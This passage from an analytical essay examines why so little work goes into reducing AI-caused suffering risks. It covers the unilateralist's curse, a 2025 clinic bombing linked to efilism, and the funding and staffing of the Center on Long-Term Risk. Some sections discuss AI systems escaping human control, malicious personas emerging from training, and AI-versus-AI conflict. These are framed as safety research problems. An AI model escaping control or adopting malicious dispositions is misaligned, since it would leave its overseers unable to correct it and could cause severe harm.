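In the discussion under those plans, one reader called the exchange lopsided because suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own values, while the other side only had to mention outcomes it should already have considered terrible. The foundation replied that both documents recommended moral uncertainty and honest argument, and that balanced writing would be more persuasive anyway. The reader has a point, but suffering-focused pessimism could inspire violence, while neglect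 of s-risks probably couldn't, which is some justification for treating the two sides differently.

The guidelines also make public statements harder to interpret. If a group asks its writers not to dwell on how bad the future might be, its publications will be less pessimistic whatever its members privately believe.

### The unilateralist's curse

Beckstead recommended that writers mention the unilateralist's curse, which explains why one person's judgement is a poor basis for a drastic act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want to promote the common good and could each take some action alone. If the action is in fact harmful, it takes only one person who misjudges it for the harm to happen. If N people judge independently, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking the action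 good, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five people each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 100 people, even a 1% chance of error each gives 63%. The figures would be lower if people tended to make the same mistakes. If all five always judged alike, the chance would be 10%.

One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. He thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

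Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence and reasoning first. If the five people in the example acted only when at least three agreed, the chance of a harmful act would fall from 41% to under 1%. If they can't communicate, each can suppose that their own decision determines whether the act happens. That would mean everyone else had decided against acting, which is evidence that the action is bad. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

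*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse arises only because the people in the basic model fail to make this adjustment. That is true, and the original paper discusses it, but a person prepared to kill for a theory is unlikely to be so careful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the original paper concedes that history does not clearly support the principle. Some people who defied a consensus did a lot of good. But a society could not recover from extinction, as it can from many bad decisions by individuals.

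The model doesn't fully fit a convinced pro-extinctionist, because it assumes that everyone has the same goal and disagrees only about how to achieve it, while someone who wants humanity to end has a different goal. The arithmetic still applies, though, because the more people are able to cause a catastrophe, the more likely it is that at least one of them wants to.

The curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block something good. If each of five funders could stop a useful research project, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would stop it. Caution about publishing ideas on suffering can therefore go too far, particularly when any one funder or editor has a veto.

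### The Palm Springs bombing

In May 2025 a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The Associated Press reported that the FBI was treating the attack as terrorism and that the suspect's writings seemed to express antinatalism, the view that people should not have children (Raza and Tucker, 2025, *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life' writings*). A manifesto attributed to him went further and hoped for the end of all life on Earth, an idea its supporters call efilism, according to The Intercept (2025, *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?*).

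Neither report mentions research on s-risks, and neither do two analyses by extremism researchers, Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025) and Baumgartner's *Killing for Nothing* (2025). The closest connection is that the purported manifesto cited negative utilitarianism among other fringe philosophies, according to ASIS International's *Explosion Rocks California IVF Clinic in Apparent Extremist Attack* (2025). Someone can find that theory, or efilism, without reading about AI or s-risks. The reports describe a man who drew on online videos and forums, though they don't establish everything he had read.

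The case is also weak evidence about how supporters of efilism usually behave. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* puts their number at perhaps a few hundred, and Pozzoli writes that nobody had previously linked the ideology to extremist violence. Some prominent supporters had justified or played down violence, but The Intercept found that one of the movement's best-known figures condemned the bombing. The suspect had written that he had borderline personality disorder. The authorities arrested a possible accomplice in June, so he may not have acted alone.

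The Palm Springs attack does show that a person with pro-extinction views can turn to violence, which was only a worry in 2019. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that year that they knew of no specific cases of wrongful aggression, and the reports on the attack don't identify the attacker as a member of their community.

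## Why do so few people work on making AI failure less bad?

Most research on making AI failure less bad comes from people worried about s-risks, and very few people work on s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 for 2026. Its *Team* page lists nine staff, six of them researchers, and four affiliates. In mid-2026 the center estimated that work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) amounted to about 2.5 full-time jobs. The other main group, the Center for Reducing Suffering, relies entirely on individual donors. It hoped to raise $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff (*CRS Fundraiser 2025*, 2025).

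AI safety as a whole has grown rapidly. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion.

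| | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 sought for 2026 | 9 staff |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | $200,000 sought for 2026 | About 3 full-time posts if it met the goal |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety work | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | About 75 staff |
| All 13 funders | About $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | No total available |

The two groups hoped to raise about $1 for every $3,000 that the funders expected to give. The comparison is rough, because some of the $1.85 billion may be counted twice and a fundraising goal is not a whole budget. But even if the two groups spent five times what they hoped to raise, that would be under 0.2% of what the funders expected to give. 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worked on s-risks. Coefficient Giving probably has more people than that giving money to AI safety, and AI safety organisations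 had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, not counting many academics.

Other groups do related work without calling it s-risk research. OpenAI and Anthropic have studied malicious personas. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others offered up to $10 million in 2026 for research on safety among multiple AI systems. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on cooperation between advanced AIs, planned to give up to $100 million across all its causes. Its co-founder Jonas Vollmer also co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Macroscopic helps fund. The center's other funders include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and individual donors. A shortage of sympathetic funders therefore can't fully explain why so few people work on making AI failure less bad, though the center's *Transparency* (2026)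 page says that a funding shortfall forced it to adopt a much smaller budget in 2023.

The center has also had trouble keeping senior staff. Its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025, and its research director, Mia Taylor, left that August. Both now sit on its board. They left for different reasons, and both reasons are among the most likely to keep others from ever joining.

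### Too unlikely, or already covered?

Many AI safety researchers may think s-risks are too improbable to work on, but no major survey appears to have asked researchers or the public how likely s-risks are. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, an older survey with responses from 75 researchers, found that they disagreed considerably about which routes to catastrophe were most likely, and that most were very unsure of their own estimates. People who disagree that much about the main scenarios probably don't share a settled view of the rarer ones.

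Individual guesses vary widely too. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* puts the chance of an s-risk by shortly after superintelligence arrives at 0.1% to 10%, far higher than 80,000 Hours' "very low" suggests.

Some sceptics argue that developers who can't align an AI also can't aim it precisely enough to create a hell by accident, so a misaligned AI will be indifferent to people. This is a reasonable argument against expecting many near misses. It doesn't cover wars between AIs, or malice that emerges from ordinary training mistakes, as it did in GPT-4o.

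A low probability would justify a small field, but perhaps not one this small. If s-risks made up 1% of the expected harm from AI, and funders divided their money in proportion to harm, s-risks would get about $18.5 million a year, some 30 times what the two groups hoped to raise. This rule is crude because it ignores how much good the money can do, so someone who thinks the work is hopeless could accept the 1% and still give nothing.

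Others believe that alignment would take care of s-risks. It would help with many of them, but it mainly addresses misaligned AI that nobody controls, which is only one of the three sources of suffering from AI that *The moral blind spot in AI governance* distinguishes. The other two are people who misuse AI and uncontrolled AI that has adopted society's flawed values. Preventing extinction isn't enough either. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* points out that an AI could obey an order to keep humans alive while trapping them in an unbearable existence.

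The belief that alignment would solve s-risks is a good reason to work on alignment first, but it hardly justifies having almost nobody prepare for alignment to fail.

### Can anyone do useful work this early?

For six years, Clifton believed that reducing s-risks was the most important work in the world. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explained that he had come to think "we are clueless about the sign" of such work, meaning that nobody can tell whether it reduces suffering or adds to it. The center's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view, but its remaining staff and board had not.

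Taylor and Tristan Cook, who took over from Clifton, replied that they took these arguments seriously but still thought the work should continue. They agreed that the low probability of s-risks makes it harder to be sure that a measure helps. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of the worst outcome from 0.5% to 0.45%. It would do no net good if it also raised the chance of an outcome a tenth as bad from 10% to 10.5%, a change too small for anyone to measure in advance.

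Clifton's doubt is serious, but it isn't a reason to favour prevention, because he thought it plausible that people are equally clueless about efforts to improve total welfare in general, which would include preventing extinction. He moved to Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic, to lead its grants for animal welfare, but wasn't confident that this work avoided the same problem.

The usual reply to such doubts is that researchers don't have to predict the distant future in detail. An agent tends to keep pursuing its goals as its surroundings change, so shaping the goals of the first very powerful AIs might have lasting effects that are easier to foresee. This reply depends on those goals surviving, which is uncertain if an AI can modify itself or build successors.

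Researchers can also study a measure now and decide later whether to use it, as the center does. DiGiovanni was among the researchers who came to share Clifton's doubts, but he now leads the work on SPIs, which the center considers unusually likely to help rather than harm.

The lack of obvious next steps probably discourages even people who think progress is possible. One reader of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* wrote that people are normally complacent about any danger that doesn't immediately affect their lives, including nuclear war. The reader thought asking people to do something specific next week would achieve more than asking why they weren't obsessed with the topic. Alignment researchers can offer newcomers a long list of experiments to run, while newcomers to SPIs had no introductory course until 2026.

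### Different values

Taylor left for Forethought because she expected to do more good working on other priorities. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), this was largely because her ethical views differed from the center's, and she was not suffering-focused. The center says that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. Someone who disagrees can still want to prevent s-risks, as Taylor did, but is more likely to think other work is more valuable.

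A field can be left almost empty even if people think it is only slightly less valuable than another, because most people have only one job. Suppose 1,000 researchers all rate a year of prevention work at 100 and a year of softening work at 90. If each chooses the better option, all 1,000 will work on prevention. As more people join prevention, the value of adding another should fall, and at some point the next researcher should choose softening. But this corrects the imbalance only if researchers notice the change and can find softening jobs.

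This seems a better explanation than indifference to suffering. It also suggests that advocates don't need to convert anyone to a suffering-focused view. They could instead show people who already care about s-risks that an additional researcher would achieve more working on them than in a crowded part of alignment.

### An unpleasant subject

Some people avoid the topic of s-risks because thinking about it is distressing. One commenter on *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* described psychological trauma related to pain and wrote, "The fear is what keeps me away." The commenter suspected that a few alignment researchers stay away for similar reasons. Such people would be hard to count because they are unlikely to join discussions about s-risks.

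The daily work is less grim than the subject. Researchers on SPIs mostly do game theory, and those on personas mostly train and test language models. The subject also doesn't seem to put everyone off. In 2025 the center received a record number of applications for its summer fellowship, but took only four fellows so that it could mentor them well. It took eight in 2026. The record may reflect the rapid growth of AI safety rather than unusual interest in s-risks, but it suggests that the center could have found more people if it had had more staff to train them.

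### Reputation and secrecy

People may also worry about being associated with the view that humanity should die out. The same worry led to the 2019 communication guidelines. Nobody knows how many careers it has affected, but it has not stopped the center from getting money from large AI safety funders or working with mainstream researchers.

*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues for discussing suffering openly, partly because language models learn from what people write. It argues that if people publicly reject cruelty, models will pick up some of that attitude, though it calls this effect weak. Public discussion of s-risks could also have the opposite effect, since it adds descriptions of cruel AIs to the training data. In 2025 the center was investigating whether descriptions of bad behaviour in that data make models behave worse.

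Caution about sensitive ideas has a more obvious drawback. Outsiders can't check or extend research they haven't seen, and students may not know that it exists. The center kept private much of its research on when to intervene, as well as an "overseer's manual" on avoiding serious mistakes in acausal trade, a hypothetical kind of cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can predict one another. In 2025 it wrote summaries of the manual for its collaborators. Secrecy does make sense for research that could help someone make threats.

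The center has since become more open about SPIs. It has published its research agenda, and in August 2026 it ran a four-week online course that took five to seven hours a week. The course also helped it identify potential hires.

### Measures that nobody can fully test

A company can test whether a model lies or resists instructions before releasing it. Nobody can fully test a measure that matters only after an AI has escaped, because the test would require an escape. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as the center's tests of whether models rule out SPIs. A good result would show that the model had the right disposition during the test, but not that it would keep that disposition after escaping.

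This makes softening hard to fund as well as hard to study. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written to recruit staff for Coefficient Giving, says that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, or about $1.2 million every two weeks. A grantmaker who spent two weeks assessing an unusual $400,000 proposal would fall well behind that pace, even if the proposal was excellent. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that it expects to turn down many good proposals.

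Larger proposals might be easier to justify, but small organisations with few managers can't grow quickly. A shortage of people limits the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on SPIs and also makes it harder for the group to grow, because few people are available to train newcomers, write proposals or produce the results that would attract more money.

### Would more softening mean less prevention?

Prevention is also short of people. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Moving some of them to softening would therefore weaken prevention.

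There is still a case for moving alignment researchers to this work. Many measures that would make failure less bad require changes to how an AI is built or trained, which alignment researchers understand best. The first people to work on s-risks mostly chose the subject because of their values and had no particular advantage in machine learning. Alignment researchers are also well placed to notice when a new kind of system makes an old idea for limiting harm practical.

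Suppose 1,100 people work on preventing AI failure, and the probability of failure is inversely proportional to their number. Moving ten of them to work on making failure less bad would raise that probability by about 0.9%, for example from 10% to 10.09%. To make up for this, those ten would have to cut the severity of failure by just over 0.9%. That seems achievable for a group four times the size of the current effort on SPIs, though nobody knows whether they could.

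The result depends on who moves. If the ten were exceptional researchers who did 5% of all useful prevention work, they would have to cut severity by 5% to make up for the loss. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* advises people with a promising idea for solving alignment to keep working on it, and favors recruiting people from outside both fields instead. That would take no one away from prevention, but newcomers would need longer to learn how modern AI systems work.

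So far, researchers have often moved from softening groups to other parts of AI safety. Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) listed the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research among the places where its former fellows had gone. Daniel Tan, whom the center hired from its 2025 fellowship, began a sabbatical with another organisation's alignment team in May 2026 and may stay there. Softening groups have thus trained people for the rest of the field, which weakens the complaint that they take talent from it.

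Some work builds skills that are useful for both prevention and softening, so people don't have to choose between them. In the first half of 2026, for example, the center's researchers mentored 15 people on three projects about how language models generalise and how to control what they learn. Work such as SPIs competes more with prevention because it would do little to stop an AI from escaping.

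### The center's move toward mainstream research

In February 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk announced a change of strategy. It reasoned that many promising technical measures against s-risks would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes or the wider community of safety researchers. A surrogate goal, for example, is no use unless a developer is willing to install it. The center therefore wanted to become known by the end of the year as a leader in one area of research that these groups valued.

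The center considered three topics involving language models and chose the first, how models acquire personas. The second was how models behave in long exchanges with one another, which bears directly on conflict. The third was how to build AI assistants for strategic and conceptual research, which the center expected companies to neglect in favour of assistants for engineering.

The choice quickly succeeded by the center's own aims. Its researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, which OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up. The center also led work on inoculation prompting, which Anthropic adopted. This kind of research gives results within months, which helps with funding and recruitment. Grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute supported the experiments on spite.

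Advice from outsiders has also changed the work on SPIs. At a workshop in February 2026, people from other organisations urged the center to clarify the underlying concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The center included both suggestions in the agenda it published that April.

But mainstream teams may do the research they value without the center's help. Wichers and colleagues developed inoculation prompting independently, so the center may have sped up its development only slightly. To make a distinctive contribution, the center would have to ask questions that others don't, such as whether a malicious persona could return after an AI escapes.

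The popular topic can also draw people away from the neglected one. Six of the eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on personas, one worked on SPIs and one on broader strategy. Four of the six staff researchers do experiments. Some of this imbalance is sensible, since experiments need more people and newcomers can start on them sooner. But it leaves very few people working on what happens when bargaining between AIs fails, a danger the center has long considered important.

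The center's recent focus on malevolent personas brings its research closer to s-risks while keeping it useful to companies, which have their own reasons not to sell a malicious model. Companies have less reason to spend money on SPIs, which would mostly help in conflicts between future AIs. In its updates through the summer of 2026, the center reports no company that has adopted one.
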